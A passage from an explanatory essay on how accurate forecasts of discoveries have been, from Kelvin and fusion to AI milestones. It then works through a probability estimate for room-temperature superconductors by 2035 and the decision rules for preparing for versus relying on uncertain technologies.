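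Physicists later found such a source, as Bahcall (2000) recounts in *How the Sun Shines*. Henri Becquerel discovered radioactivity in 1896, and in 1903 Pierre Curie and Albert Laborde announced that radium gives off heat continuously. Two scientists almost immediately suggested that radioactivity powered the sun. They were wrong, since the sun is mostly hydrogen and contains little radioactive material. In 1920 Francis Aston found that four hydrogen nuclei weigh slightly more than one helium nucleus, and Arthur Eddington realised that the sun could shine by turning hydrogen into helium. The lost mass would supply enough energy for about 100 billion years. Kragh (2022) considers the problem satisfactorily solved only with Hans Bethe's theory of the late 1930s, more than seventy years after Kelvin's essay.

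The sun is 4.6 billion years old, about nine times the age that Kelvin considered almost certainly too high. He allowed for an undiscovered source of heat only when predicting the sun's future, so the exception did not cover his estimate of its age. This was inconsistent, because a source that could heat the sun for the next billion years could also have heated it for the last billion.

The exception saved Kelvin's forecast about the future, but only by making it nearly impossible to refute. If the sun faded, he would be right, and if it kept shining, he could say that it must have an unknown source of heat. He would have made a more useful forecast by giving the exception a probability. Charles Darwin had estimated that erosion took 300 million years to wear away the Weald, a valley in southern England. The estimate was crude, but Kelvin could have treated it as evidence of an unknown source.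 If he had given such a source a 10 per cent chance of existing, and had thought the geological evidence five times as likely if it existed as if it didn't, he should have raised that chance to 36 per cent. Instead he used his limit on the sun's age to attack Darwin's figure, and Darwin removed all specific timescales from the last editions of *On the Origin of Species*.

### Fusion power

Physicists have tried since the 1950s to get usable energy from fusion, a reaction similar to the one in the sun. In 1955 Homi Bhabha, the head of India's atomic energy programme, predicted at a United Nations conference in Geneva that someone would find a method of controlling fusion within two decades. This was an occurrence prediction with a deadline, and people later predicted many other dates.

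| Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| Bhabha, 1955: a method of controlled fusion within twenty years | In 1975 every fusion experiment still used far more energy than it produced |
| American government planners, 1976: a demonstration power plant between 1990 and 2005, depending on the budget | Budgets fell below the lowest level in the plan, and nobody built the plant |
| The international ITER project, 2006: a first test of its reactor in 2016 | A revised plan of 2024 puts the start of research in 2034 and operation with the full fuel mixture in 2039 |
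| National Ignition Facility, after completing its laser in 2009: more fusion energy than laser energy by 2012 | Achieved in December 2022 |
| The company Helion, 2023: electricity for Microsoft from 2028 | Not yet due |

People who work on fusion often blame its delays on a lack of money, and the 1976 plan partly supports them. It set out five budgets, and its planners warned that fusion power might never arrive on the smallest one. Their prediction depended on funding that Congress did not provide, so the lack of a power plant doesn't show that they were wrong. But ITER and the National Ignition Facility both received billions of dollars and still fell ten years or more behind schedule.

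Fusion research also advanced. Physicists judge a magnetic reactor by multiplying the fuel's density, its temperature and the time it holds its heat. Between the late 1960s and the late 1990s they raised this figure more than a thousandfold. In 1997 the European reactor JET produced about two-thirds as much fusion power as it took to heat the fuel. Researchers were overcoming most of the obstacles that Bhabha's generation knew about, but they kept meeting others, such as turbulence that let heat leak out of the fuel much faster than theory had predicted.

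Kelvin's estimate was too low because he assumed he had counted every heat source, and there was one he didn't know about. The fusion forecasters made the same mistake about obstacles, so their dates were too early.

No fusion plant has yet supplied electricity to a grid, but by 2025 private investors had put nearly $10 billion into fusion companies. One of the largest, Commonwealth Fusion Systems, was planning at the time to switch on a test reactor in 2027 and open a power plant in Virginia in the early 2030s.

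### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

Two famous failures say little about how such forecasts usually turn out. A few researchers have therefore scored whole collections of them.

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American research organisation, published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked eight experts to rate each one on a five-point scale, from a remarkable prediction that had come true to one that left the reader wondering why it had been made. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, reports that the panel judged about 45 per cent of the forecasts accurate.

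Kahn and Wiener had expected to do much better. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates on the list. They would also have backed some of the innovations on a second list, of 25 "less likely" ones, at odds of five to one, or 83 per cent. Muehlhauser infers that they thought the first hundred more likely than that. If they gave each of the hundred a 90 per cent chance, their average Brier score was 0.45, far worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50 per cent every time. Muehlhauser also considers that "very likely" could mean as little as 65 per cent, which would still give them a score of about 0.29.

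The study's weakness is that nobody knows how hard the questions were. A result of 45 per cent is impressive if well-informed people in 1967 would have expected only a fifth of these innovations, but poor if they would have expected two-thirds. Muehlhauser points out that no poll of their expectations exists. Some items, such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit", were also so vague that the panel could hardly agree about them.

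About 80 per cent of the forecasts about computers and communication were right, compared with fewer than half in each other field. Albright suggests that computing and communications equipment was already becoming steadily cheaper and more capable in 1967, so forecasters could extend the trend.

Albright did not separate forecasts that needed a discovery from those that needed only development, but the best- and worst-rated items allow a rough comparison.

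- Direct broadcasting from satellites to homes was among the best. Engineers had already put communications satellites in orbit, and mainly needed more powerful transmitters and cheaper receivers.
- Cheap worldwide communication, "perhaps using satellites, lasers, and light pipes", was also among the best. Light pipes, now called optical fibres, did need a missing ingredient, because the glass of 1967 absorbed too much light. Charles Kao and George Hockham had argued the year before that purer glass would solve the problem, and the company Corning made a suitable fibre in 1970.
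- Human hibernation, for hours or for months, took two of the four worst places. Squirrels provide an existence proof that a mammal can do it, but nobody has found out how to make a person do it safely.
- Digging and mining with nuclear explosives was also among the worst. Engineers already knew how to do this, and the United States had blasted an enormous crater in Nevada in 1962. People decided that they didn't want it.

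The forecast about communication could have come true even if any one method had failed, since satellites might have worked if the glass had never improved. The hibernation forecast had no alternative method. The nuclear example shows that a forecast can fail even when it requires no discovery.

### Why one study finds 14 per cent and another 76

In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (2013), Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues compared published forecasts from government documents and other sources. Each forecast gave a date for an event and counted as a success if the actual wait was within 30 per cent of the predicted wait. For example, a forecast made in 2000 for 2010 succeeded if the event happened between 2007 and 2013. Of forecasts up to ten years ahead, 38 or 39 per cent succeeded, compared with only 14 per cent of those for eleven years or more.

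Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, reached a much more favorable conclusion. They took 81 statements about land warfare technology in 2020 from five works of the 1990s, one of them a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists scored the statements from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). A technology counted as available if anyone in the world had a tested prototype, was selling it or was using it. The average score was 0.76.

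The scoring rules explain part of the gap. Suppose someone in 1995 predicted a weapon for 2020 and an army had it by 2005. Kott and Perconti would count this as a success, because the weapon existed by the deadline. Fye and colleagues would count it as a failure, because the weapon came fifteen years early and their rule allows an error of seven and a half.

Kott and Perconti's method also favours the forecasters. They left out statements too vague to assess. Their list includes both a forecast that aircraft would carry electromagnetic guns and a forecast that they would not, so at least one was bound to do well. They did not count important technologies that the forecasters missed, and they acknowledge this as a serious limitation. Both held senior posts at the Army's research laboratory, and they concluded that long-range forecasts are useful for deciding which research to fund.

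Some of the original forecasters had written that a technology might appear by 2020 if research in a certain area made enough progress. Kott and Perconti removed these conditions and scored only the claim that the technology would appear, so readers cannot tell from their scores whether forecasts that depended on a discovery did worse than the others.

They did find a difference similar to Albright's. Forecasts about sensing, communication and information handling scored 0.87 on average, and forecasts about weapons, vehicles and armour scored 0.65. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots did better than the rest, but could not explain why from their data. Many of the successful information technologies relied on computer chips, and forecasters could count on chips to improve steadily.

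Fye and colleagues also found that experts were best at predicting whether an event would happen, and quantitative methods were best at predicting when. This makes sense if experts know which problems can be solved but have little sense of how long that will take.

### Science-fiction writers and futurists

Two 2022 reviews of individual forecasters reached opposite conclusions. Holden Karnofsky, then a head of Open Philanthropy, commissioned a team to collect and score predictions by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Asimov and Clarke were right nearly half the time, and Heinlein did much worse. Karnofsky called his review *The track record of futurists seems … fine*, meaning mainly that the record gives no reason to dismiss long-range forecasting as hopeless.

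Dan Luu, a software engineer, replied in *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy*. He checked predictions by other well-known futurists, including Ray Kurzweil and Michio Kaku, and found that most were right less than about a tenth of the time. The few who did well knew one field thoroughly and kept to it. Luu also thought the scorers in Karnofsky's review had been too generous.

Much of their disagreement is about how to score predictions that are partly right. If someone predicted that "people will carry telephones everywhere and use them to control their homes", one scorer might give credit for the telephones while another marks the whole prediction wrong. Luu is more convincing on the scoring, because a partly right forecast can be useless to someone who needed the other part. But neither review shows whether long-range forecasting is possible for people who try hard to be accurate,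 since Asimov had stories to sell and a futurist on a lecture tour earns more from a surprising prediction than from a cautious one.

### Forecasts of AI

In 1957 Herbert Simon, a pioneer of AI, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. A computer first beat the champion in a match in 1997. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, made since 1950. In more than a third, the predicted date was roughly 15 to 25 years away. Experts gave much the same dates as other people, and the predictions that had already failed looked much like those whose dates had not arrived. This is good evidence that people were not calculating their dates from anything, but it doesn't show that every later forecast must be too early.

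More recently, forecasters have instead underestimated how fast AI would progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with an excellent record on short-range questions. The superforecasters' median date for an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad was 2035, and the AI experts' was 2030. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The institute scored the tournament's first results that year. Across this question and three other tests of AI, the superforecasters had on average given about a 10 per cent chance that progress would be as fast as it was, and the experts about 25 per cent.

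The experts did better, but both groups were too cautious. The same improvements in language models produced all four results, so the failures were not independent. On the tournament's other subjects, the two groups were about equally accurate.

The institute reached a similar conclusion in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026), judging from recent test scores that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. This judgment is provisional because most of the forecast dates have not yet passed. A high test score also does not guarantee the practical results that people forecast alongside the scores.

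Forecasters have kept moving their dates earlier. Sarma and colleagues report that a large survey of AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, 13 years earlier than the median in a survey from the year before. Good forecasters should not be able to predict the direction of their next revision, because if they could, they would already have made it. One large revision may reflect a single surprise, but repeated revisions in the same direction suggest that forecasters are reacting too slowly to new evidence.

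In the same survey, the researchers' median date for when machines could take over all occupations, rather than all tasks, was 2116. It is hard to see how both dates could be careful estimates, which is a reason not to read too much into such medians.

### Asking AI models to predict research

Researchers can also test forecasting without waiting decades by asking an AI model about discoveries published after its training data ended. Wu, Lu and colleagues built such a test in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026), using 4,760 results published in eight sciences between January 2024 and March 2026. They asked six models whether a result would be achieved, by what method and when.

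The models correctly predicted whether a result would be achieved between 45 and 53 per cent of the time. A model that always answered "no" would have scored 57 per cent. GPT-5.4, the newest of the six, did only about one percentage point better on results from before its cutoff, which it could have read about, so the low scores can't be due only to a lack of foresight. Many of the false statements were slightly altered versions of true ones. In one pair, the true statement was that a new kind of drug strengthened the painkilling effect of opioids in mice, and the false one was that it did not. GPT-5.4 rejected the true statement and accepted the false one. Someone could have a good sense of where pharmacology was going and still get that pair wrong.

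The models did much better at choosing the right method from a list of four, where GPT-5.4 scored 79 per cent. The people who set the test had already described the discovery and put it on the list, so the models only had to recognise it. When the models had to propose a method themselves, GPT-5.4 scored only 3.3 out of 10 for how well its proposals matched what scientists had done, though it scored better for feasibility. This fits Rescher's view that the content of a discovery is the hard part to foresee.

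All six models tended to give dates that were too late, by about nine months on average for GPT-5.4 and three years for the older GPT-4o. Wu and colleagues treat this as a systematic error, but even a perfect forecaster would show some of it, because their sample includes only results that had appeared by March 2026. If ten discoveries each have a one in ten chance of arriving this year, a sensible forecaster will expect each one much later, and will look too pessimistic about any that do arrive this year. OpenAI has released stronger models since GPT-5.4, so these scores don't show the best that AI can now do.

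### Three biases in the record

The forecasts people remember are a biased sample. Writers on fusion often quote Bhabha, and writers on atomic power often quote Rutherford's "moonshine". People remember very bad forecasts because they are funny and very good ones because they seem uncanny, but they forget correct, ordinary ones, such as a 1960 forecast that a certain plastic would be a little cheaper in 1970. This bias could make the record look better or worse than it is. Albright avoided much of it by collecting every forecast from one book, *The Year 2000*, but some remains because the book was itself famous.

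Vague wording usually makes a forecasting record look better. Kurzweil reviewed 147 of his own predictions for 2009 and judged 86 per cent of them correct or essentially correct. When Armstrong asked volunteers to assess Kurzweil's predictions for the same year, they accepted fewer than half. Professional scorers also struggle with vague forecasts. Most of Kott and Perconti's assessors gave half marks to the forecast that "a combat air platform will use tilt-rotor", and one gave it nothing. The US Marines have flown a tilt-rotor aircraft since 2007, but mainly to carry troops and supplies. Kott and Perconti also calculated that 89 per cent of the forecasts were right in the sense of pointing to promising research. Bhabha's forecast about fusion would also count as right by that standard.

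Long-range forecasts also have few outcomes. Kott and Perconti cite a study of 18 forecasts made in 1981 about mental health care, of which 13 (72 per cent) had proved correct thirty years later. With so few cases, the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 49 to 88 per cent. Even a longer list may contain less evidence than it seems to. If computer chips had stopped improving in 1975, many of Kahn and Wiener's successful forecasts about computers would have failed together, so counting each success separately partly counts the same observation many times. The hindcasts of technology costs had thousands of outcomes, but only for products already on sale.

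Muehlhauser (2019) looked for better evidence in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* and concluded that it is difficult to learn much from past long-range forecasts. Few forecasters had stated how confident they were, and there was usually no simpler method to compare their forecasts with. Open Philanthropy paid the team behind the 2013 study to do a new study of long-range forecasts, but its results were hard to learn from for some of the same reasons.

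### The direction and size of the errors

Forecasters have erred in both directions, so the record does not support a general rule that they expect discoveries too soon. Kahn and Wiener, Bhabha, and Simon did, but Kelvin and the tournament forecasters of 2022 made the opposite mistake. Fye and colleagues found that forecasts were as likely to put an event too late as too early. That result may slightly undercount overly optimistic forecasts, because an event that never happens has no date to compare with the forecast.

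The errors are large in both directions. Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as wrong if it never came true or if its date was off by more than 30 per cent of the waiting time, which is four and a half years for a fifteen-year forecast. By that rule, 86 per cent of forecasts for eleven years or more were wrong. Some of the cases above missed by more than four and a half years.

| Forecast | Predicted wait | Actual wait | Error |
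|---|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1957: computer chess champion | 10 years | 40 years | 4 times too short |
| Bhabha, 1955: controlled fusion | 20 years | 67 years, counting the laser result of 2022 | More than 3 times too short |
| National Ignition Facility, 2009: more energy out than the laser put in | 3 years | 13 years | 4 times too short |
| Superforecasters, 2022: AI gold medal in mathematics | 13 years | 3 years | 4 times too long |

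These four forecasts are well known partly because they were wrong, so an error of a factor of three or four is not typical. But the forecasters were all well informed, and three of the forecasts were about work already under way.

The best-supported difference in success rates is between fields. Forecasts that could rely on steadily improving computers came true about 80 to 90 per cent of the time in both Albright's study and Kott and Perconti's, while success rates in other fields ranged from under half to about two-thirds. No study has measured the success rate for forecasts that needed a discovery, because none recorded which ones did.

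## How a forecaster should treat such a claim

Without a measured success rate to start from, a forecaster can still estimate the chance of a discovery in five steps:

1. State the result by what it must do, with a test and a deadline.
2. List what people still have to find. For each item, ask whether anyone can name it, whether anyone has shown that it is possible, and whether the effort to find it is growing.
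3. Start from a base rate, adjust it for stated reasons, and give a range.
4. Separate the discovery from its use.
5. Decide in advance which observations would change the estimate, and by how much.

### Wording the forecast

Ching-Wu Chu, a leader of the team that reported the 151-kelvin record, told Cold Facts that "with enough people working on it and given enough time" the finding should realise its potential. He may be right, but he gives no date, so continued failure would not prove him wrong.

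A better forecast would be that, by the end of 2035, two laboratories with no staff in common will publish measurements showing that the same material has zero resistance and expels magnetic fields at 20 °C and ordinary pressure, and that it still has both properties a day later.

The forecast requires two laboratories because physicists have repeatedly announced breakthroughs that proved irreproducible, mistaken or even fraudulent, as Communications of the ACM notes. In 2023 a Korean team announced that a compound called LK-99 superconducted well above room temperature. Other laboratories found within weeks that it did not, but a forecast that required only an announcement would already have come true.

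The extra day matters because pressure quenching, the method behind the 151-kelvin record, produces an unstable state. When Deng and colleagues let one of their samples warm to room temperature, its critical temperature fell from 147 to 143 kelvins. A room-temperature superconductor made this way would have to remain stable at temperatures that damage the present samples.

### What people still have to find

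| What is missing | Can anyone name it? | Has anyone shown that it is possible? | Is effort growing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A material that can superconduct at 20 °C and ordinary pressure | Only by family, such as hydrogen compounds or cuprates | No | Yes, especially computer searches |
| A way to make it and keep it from breaking down | Partly, since quenching and thin films are candidates | Only for superconductors that work at much lower temperatures | Yes |
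| A way to turn it into affordable products | Engineers can list the requirements but not the method | Yes for cuprates, at a high price | Probably not until there is a material |

Physicists disagree most about whether a suitable material exists. In a conventional superconductor, the critical temperature depends on how fast the atoms vibrate and how strongly the vibrations bind the electrons. Several teams have estimated an upper limit of 300 to 600 kelvins at ordinary pressure. In *The Maximum Tc of Conventional Superconductors at Ambient Pressure* (2025), Gao, Cerqueira and colleagues object that one such estimate combines fast vibrations with strong binding, while in their calculations for more than 20,000 metals, materials with very fast vibrations usually had weak binding. Their best candidates, two compounds of lithium and hydrogen with silver or gold, should superconduct at no more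 than about 116 kelvins. They conclude that a conventional room-temperature superconductor at ordinary pressure is "extremely unlikely", though no law forbids it.

Later that year, *Predicted high-Tc superconductivity above 130 K in metastable cubic MH4 compounds* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reported a calculated transition temperature of 133 kelvins for a compound of palladium and hydrogen. This is above what Gao's team considered close to the practical limit, and the physicists Yue-Wen Fang and Miguel Marques worked on both papers. So the limit is not firm, but even the new figure is 160 degrees below room temperature. Neither calculation applies to cuprates.

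Quenching is less promising than the new record suggests. It preserves a state that already exists under pressure, and the record-holding cuprate superconducts only up to 164 kelvins even under pressure. To reach room temperature, physicists would probably have to quench a hydrogen compound from a far higher pressure. A year before the record, Gao and colleagues called that idea "highly speculative". The record showed that quenching works on a cuprate, a very different material.

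Effort is growing unevenly. Prasankumar and colleagues report that DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and ByteDance have released tools or data for finding new materials. But *Superconductor discovery in the emerging paradigm of Materials Informatics* (2025) reports that experimenters have made only a few dozen of the thousands of superconductors that theorists have predicted at very high pressure. Doubling the number of predictions will not double the number of discoveries if chemists can't make the compounds.

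Some experts are more hopeful. In *The current status and future development of high-temperature conventional superconductivity*, Eremets (2024) called room-temperature superconductivity "highly probable" in the near future and expected the field to move towards ordinary pressure after that. If the result of Song and colleagues holds up, he was right about the temperature. But he gave no date for the move to ordinary pressure, and this forecast needs one.

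### From the base rates to a range

Laplace's rule gives a 25 per cent chance of a discovery by the end of 2040 if we count the years without one from 1986, and 11 per cent if we count from 1911. In the table, we adjust these figures for the earlier deadline and for what physicists have learned.

| Adjustment | Counting from 1986 | Counting from 1911 |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace's rule, to the end of 2040 | 25% | 11% |
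| Deadline moved to the end of 2035 | 18% | 7% |
| First-year chance of success cut from 1/2 to 1/100 | 6.1% | 4.0% |
| Multiplied by 0.6 because conventional materials look unpromising | 3.6% | 2.4% |
| Multiplied by 1.5 because effort is growing | 5.5% | 3.6% |

The largest cut comes from Davidson's proposed correction to Laplace's rule. The factor of 0.6 would be right if half the remaining chance lay with conventional superconductors and Gao's calculations eliminated four-fifths of that half. The factor of 1.5 assumes that laboratories will do 1.5 times as much useful work each year as they did in the past.

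The result is about 5 per cent. The range should be wider than the last row of the table shows, because the adjustments are judgments. A pessimist who starts with a first-year chance of 1/300, counts from 1911 and gives no credit for growing effort gets about 1 per cent. An optimist who starts with 1/50, counts from 1986 and expects effort to double gets about 11 per cent.

### Found by 2035, in use by 2040

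A discovery by 2035 would leave at least five years to put the material to use by 2040. *Hunting for Room Temperature Superconductors* (2025) lists what a useful superconductor needs besides a high critical temperature. The material must carry large currents and tolerate strong magnetic fields, and should preferably be stable, non-toxic, flexible, strong, cheap and easy to make.

To be useful, a superconductor would need a higher critical temperature than the forecast specifies, because it can carry less and less current as it warms towards that temperature. One that stopped superconducting at 25 °C would be almost useless at 20 °C. It would also have to be made in larger quantities, since the samples that Deng's team quenched were little more than a tenth of a millimetre across.

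The cuprates show how much the answer depends on what counts as use. Within about ten years of their discovery in 1986, companies were selling cuprate filters for mobile-phone masts. But a cuprate cable did not carry power in a commercial transmission grid until 2008, on Long Island.

A forecaster might estimate that, if someone finds a room-temperature superconductor by 2035, there is a 20 per cent chance that a company will be selling a product that uses it by 2040, and a 2 per cent chance that it will be carrying power in a public grid by then. Multiplying these by the 5 per cent chance of a discovery gives 1 per cent for a product and 0.1 per cent for the grid. A newspaper could report any of 5, 1 or 0.1 per cent as the chance of "room-temperature superconductors".

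### What would change the estimate

The table uses Bayes' theorem to show how some possible observations would change the estimate. The ratios are judgments, but writing them down now makes it harder to explain away bad news later.

| Observation in the next few years | How many times as likely if the forecast is true | 5% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Another laboratory confirms zero resistance in the quenched cuprate at 151 kelvins | 1.2 | 6% |
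| Chemists make a predicted hydrogen compound and it works near the predicted temperature at ordinary pressure | 3 | 14% |
| A quenched hydrogen compound superconducts above 200 kelvins at ordinary pressure | 10 | 34% |
| Chemists make several predicted compounds and all of them fall far short | 0.5 | 3% |

The passing of time without a discovery is also evidence. Suppose the forecaster thinks there is a 12 per cent chance that a room-temperature superconductor is within reach, in which case someone has a 6 per cent chance of finding it each year. Otherwise nobody will find one. Together these give a 5 per cent chance of a discovery in the nine years to the end of 2035. If the first five years pass without success, the chance that it is within reach becomes

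0.12 × 0.94⁵ / (0.12 × 0.94⁵ + 0.88) ≈ 0.09

The forecast for 2035 then falls from 5 per cent to 2, mostly because only four years are left. If the forecaster moves the deadline to 2040, which again leaves nine years, the chance is 3.9 per cent. The five failed years have therefore lowered the idea's probability by about a quarter, and a forecaster who postpones the deadline but still says 5 per cent is ignoring that evidence.

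A forecaster who starts out more confident should lower the forecast by more. Someone who gave a 90 per cent chance that the material was within reach, and a 20 per cent chance of finding it each year if so, would have started with a forecast of 78 per cent for 2035. After the same five years, that forecast should fall to 44 per cent.

### Several ingredients, several routes

A forecast that needs several discoveries is usually less likely than any one of them, but people often give it the probability of the most famous one. If a result needs three discoveries, and each has an independent 60 per cent chance of being made in time, the chance of getting all three is 0.6³, or about 22 per cent.

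But the ingredients are rarely independent. A method for finding the right compound may also show how to make it, and if all three ingredients depended on the same advance, the chance could be as high as 60 per cent. So the forecaster should ask how likely each ingredient is *if people have already found the others*. In 2015 the election analyst Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination, and calculated that a 50 per cent chance at each would give him about a 2 per cent chance overall. Trump won the nomination, and the stages were probably not independent: a candidate who has survived four is probably stronger than people thought, so his chances at the fifth should be better than even.

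The chance of each step may be very uncertain. *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates's forecast of catastrophe from AI, argues that averages mislead when this happens. Suppose each of three steps is equally likely to have a 10 per cent or a 90 per cent chance of success, and we don't know which. The average chance of completing all three is 12.5 per cent. But in seven cases out of eight the true chance is about 8 per cent or less, and in the remaining case it is 73 per cent. The average is still the right number for a single bet that someone must make today. Bates's point matters more to someone who can investigate first, because finding out which case we are in could be very valuable.

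The opposite mistake is to consider only one route when any of several would be enough. The table divides the superconductor forecast into three routes, using figures a forecaster might reasonably choose.

| Route | Ingredients and their chances | Chance by 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| A conventional compound | It exists (10%), someone identifies it (50%), and someone makes it stable (20%) | 1% |
| A cuprate or other known unconventional family | It exists (10%), and someone finds and makes it (15%) | 1.5% |
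| Something nobody has thought of | No ingredients to list | 2% |

If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99 × 0.985 × 0.98, or about 4.4 per cent. A forecaster who considered only the conventional route would have said 1 per cent. The total is close to the 5 per cent from the base rates, but this agreement is weak evidence, because a forecaster who already knows the base-rate figure can easily choose probabilities that reproduce it.

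### Whether such numbers are false precision

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, would object to using numbers like these in government. They write about the risk that AI will cause human extinction, but much of their argument applies to any unprecedented event. They see three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic: counting similar past cases, deriving the number from a reliable theory, or pointing to the forecaster's record. They argue that extinction caused by AI has no similar past cases and no reliable theory, and that no record could show who is good at such forecasts.

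Narayanan and Kapoor's most original argument is that a forecaster's record may not reveal exaggerated estimates of small risks. A forecaster who knew the true chance of every event but never announced less than 1 per cent would overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten thousand times over. They calculate that it would take about a trillion forecasts to be reasonably sure of detecting this fault with the Brier score. The problem is milder for the superconductor but still serious. If each of a set of unrelated possible discoveries had a 2 per cent chance, it would take about 250 of them, on average, for the results to favour that figure over 5 per cent by 20 to 1.

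They also make a political argument. A government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they can examine, and "experts say 3 per cent" is not such a reason. Forecasts vary so widely that a minister could find an expert to support nearly any policy. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12 per cent or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it at almost zero.

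The usual reply is that decisions imply probabilities whether or not anyone states them. The cable company, for example, could spend £1 million on preparations that would be worth £30 million if the superconductor arrived. If it refuses because it doesn't expect the money to pay off, it is acting as if the chance of the superconductor arriving were below 1 in 30. Stating that probability at least lets other people challenge it.

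This reply only partly succeeds. The refusal implies only an upper limit, and not even that if the company had another reason to refuse, such as a shortage of cash. Everyone must act on some number, but that doesn't make any particular number reliable. The reply does work against Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. As a reader commented under their essay, uncertainty applies to both sides of the argument. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how anyone can be confident about what would raise it. Narayanan and Kapoor promised to defend the claim in a later essay.

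They propose that governments choose policies that suit a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. The same reader asked why the policies shouldn't also have to work if the risk is high. With that addition the advice is good, though it still relies partly on probabilities, since someone has to decide which estimates belong in the range. Narayanan and Kapoor also accept forecasts of AI milestones, such as test scores and economic effects, where forecasters can build up a record. The superconductor falls between those milestones and the risk estimates, because it has a clear test, some theory and a rough base rate, but nobody has a record of forecasting discoveries like it.

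### Preparing for a discovery and relying on one

Someone *prepares* for a discovery by paying a little now to benefit more if it comes. Someone *relies* on a discovery by giving up something they will need if it doesn't come. Preparing pays on average when

p > C / B

where p is the probability of the discovery, C is the cost of the preparations and B is what they will be worth if it happens. Relying pays on average only when

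p > L / (L + S)

where S is what the person saves if the discovery arrives and L is what they lose if it doesn't.

Suppose an electricity company could make the same preparations at the same price. It could also cancel an ordinary power line, which would save £100 million if superconducting cables arrived in time and cost £900 million in blackouts and emergency repairs if they didn't. Preparing makes sense if the chance of the cables arriving in time is above 3.3 per cent, but cancelling the line makes sense only if that chance is above 90 per cent. At 5 per cent, the company can expect to gain £0.5 million by preparing and to lose £850 million by cancelling.

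The company doesn't need a precise forecast to reject cancellation, because every figure between 1 and 11 per cent is far below 90. The case for cancelling is even weaker than that comparison suggests, because it depends on the cables being in use and not just on a discovery. The range doesn't settle whether to spend the £1 million, because it includes figures on both sides of 3.3 per cent. If engineers could get the same benefit for £200,000, perhaps by leaving room for new cables in tunnels they were digging anyway, the threshold would fall to 0.7 per cent. That is below every figure in the range, so the optimist and the pessimist could both agree to go ahead.

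### Climate plans that count on immature technology

The International Energy Agency, which advises governments on energy, publishes a scenario in which the world's net carbon dioxide emissions from energy fall to zero by 2050. In the 2021 version, 46 per cent of the emissions cuts in 2050 came from technologies that were not yet on the market. The 2023 update lowered the share to around 35 per cent.

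Part of the fall from 46 to 35 per cent reflects real progress, such as companies announcing the first commercial sodium-ion batteries. But the IEA also changed the plan, and Down To Earth reports that the new version gave a smaller role to capturing carbon dioxide, so the fall doesn't measure only the pace of invention.

The IEA describes technologies under development as "essential" to reaching net zero, so its scenario relies on them. Relying on them is much safer than relying on a room-temperature superconductor, because engineers already have working versions of many of them and mainly need to make them cheaper and larger. The scenario also only partly fails if one of them falls short. Suppose four technologies, each with an independent 80 per cent chance of arriving on time, supply equal parts of the 35 per cent. The chance that all four arrive on time is only 41 per cent, but the average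 shortfall is 7 per cent of the planned cuts.

In *Reaching net zero emissions demands faster innovation*, the IEA advises governments to support early research, even though it considers existing clean technologies enough to make net zero possible. This is preparing for a breakthrough rather than relying on one, because the plan could still succeed if the research produced none.

McLaren and Markusson (2020), in *The co-evolution of technological promises, modelling, policies and climate change targets*, argue that governments have repeatedly relied on promised technologies when they should have prepared. They divide climate policy since about 1990 into five phases, each with its own kind of target and promised technologies. After the Kyoto agreement of 1997, for example, planners expected power stations to capture their carbon dioxide and store it underground. Companies built new fossil-fuel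 power stations that were supposedly ready for capture equipment, but hardly anyone installed it. By the Copenhagen summit in 2009, planners were also counting on power stations that would remove carbon dioxide from the air by burning plant matter and burying the gas released.

The economic models behind these plans can favour delay because of a technology that is only hoped for. Suppose that in 35 years a machine will be able to remove a tonne of carbon dioxide for £200. Discounted at 5 per cent a year, that cost is £36 today. If avoiding a tonne now costs £50, the cheapest plan is to wait for the machine. But the calculation assumes that the machine will work. If it doesn't, the carbon dioxide will already be in the air, and it will be too late to avoid it for £50 a tonne.

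McLaren and Markusson add that modellers first include a technology as an option because it makes a target cheaper to reach, but then governments delay, and soon the models can't reach the target without it. They don't accuse the modellers of bad faith.

Their history is persuasive about how the promises entered the models, but less so about how much delay they caused. Their national examples are mostly British, and governments that disliked expensive climate policies might have delayed anyway. Their list of disappointments also leaves out solar panels, which became cheap faster than many planners expected. A government that refused to count on any immature technology would have missed that success, unless it had still paid for research and early installations.

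In some industries a government has to rely on immature technology. Making cement releases carbon dioxide from the limestone itself, so a country that wants net zero must capture that gas, remove an equal amount from the air, use a different material or build less. The government can limit the damage if the technology fails by cutting emissions faster wherever known methods work, and by announcing now what it will do if carbon capture has not reached a stated scale by 2035.
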